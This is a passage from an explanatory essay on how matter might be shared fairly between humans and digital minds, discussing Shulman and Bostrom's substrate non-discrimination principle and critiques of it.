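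That weaker condition could permit very unequal shares in either direction. Digital minds could claim nearly all the asteroids, provided people were no worse off than if the asteroids had been open to everyone. People could keep nearly all of the Earth on the same terms. A digital mind might then receive very little land, but it would have little reason to complain if trade with people left it better off than open access to the land would have.

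### Is it unfair to charge people for their bulk?

Humans can't choose to need only 78 kilograms of matter. Shulman and Bostrom compare protecting them with protecting "the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos, and the British Royal Family", minorities whose support is expensive but widely accepted. The comparison works best for disabled people, who have a claim to support because their needs are not their fault. Rhinos and the royal family are protected only as long as the majority chooses to protect them, and a similar arrangement would give humanity little security.

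Supporting a small minority is also easier when it takes a small part of the total. If the whole solar system's matter is shared, the digital majority would give up almost nothing to support even a lavish human settlement. It would give up much more on Earth, where people's farms could take land that digital minds need for power.

People's claim to extra matter has to rest on their needs, not on their being made of flesh. Shulman and Bostrom adopt a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They adopt a similar principle about how the beings came into existence. Equal status doesn't require equal amounts of matter, just as it doesn't require the same benefits for disabled and non-disabled citizens. But the standard has to be consistent, so if people may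 claim 1,010 tonnes because their bodies need it, a digital mind that could run only on a heavy machine should be able to make the same kind of claim.

Mathers points out that the principle's name is misleading, because it applies only to beings with the same conscious experience. Someone who thinks only biological brains can be conscious could accept it and still give digital minds nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would avoid this problem by dropping conscious experience as a condition of being a person.

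Favouring one's own community doesn't easily justify giving humans extra shares either. Shulman and Bostrom note that people might have closer ties to digital minds that work as advisers, administrators and assistants than to human strangers on the other side of the world. They also ask whether a bare preference for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

People's claim to more matter because they need it would weaken if they could copy their minds into computers. Egalitarian philosophers often distinguish needs people can't help from expensive tastes they choose to keep. Someone who refused to become a digital mind might then seem to be choosing a body that takes 13,000 times as much matter. But a person may reasonably doubt that the copy would be conscious, or that it would be them. While those doubts remain, keeping a body is not just an expensive taste, and it would be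 unfair to make people risk their lives to save matter.
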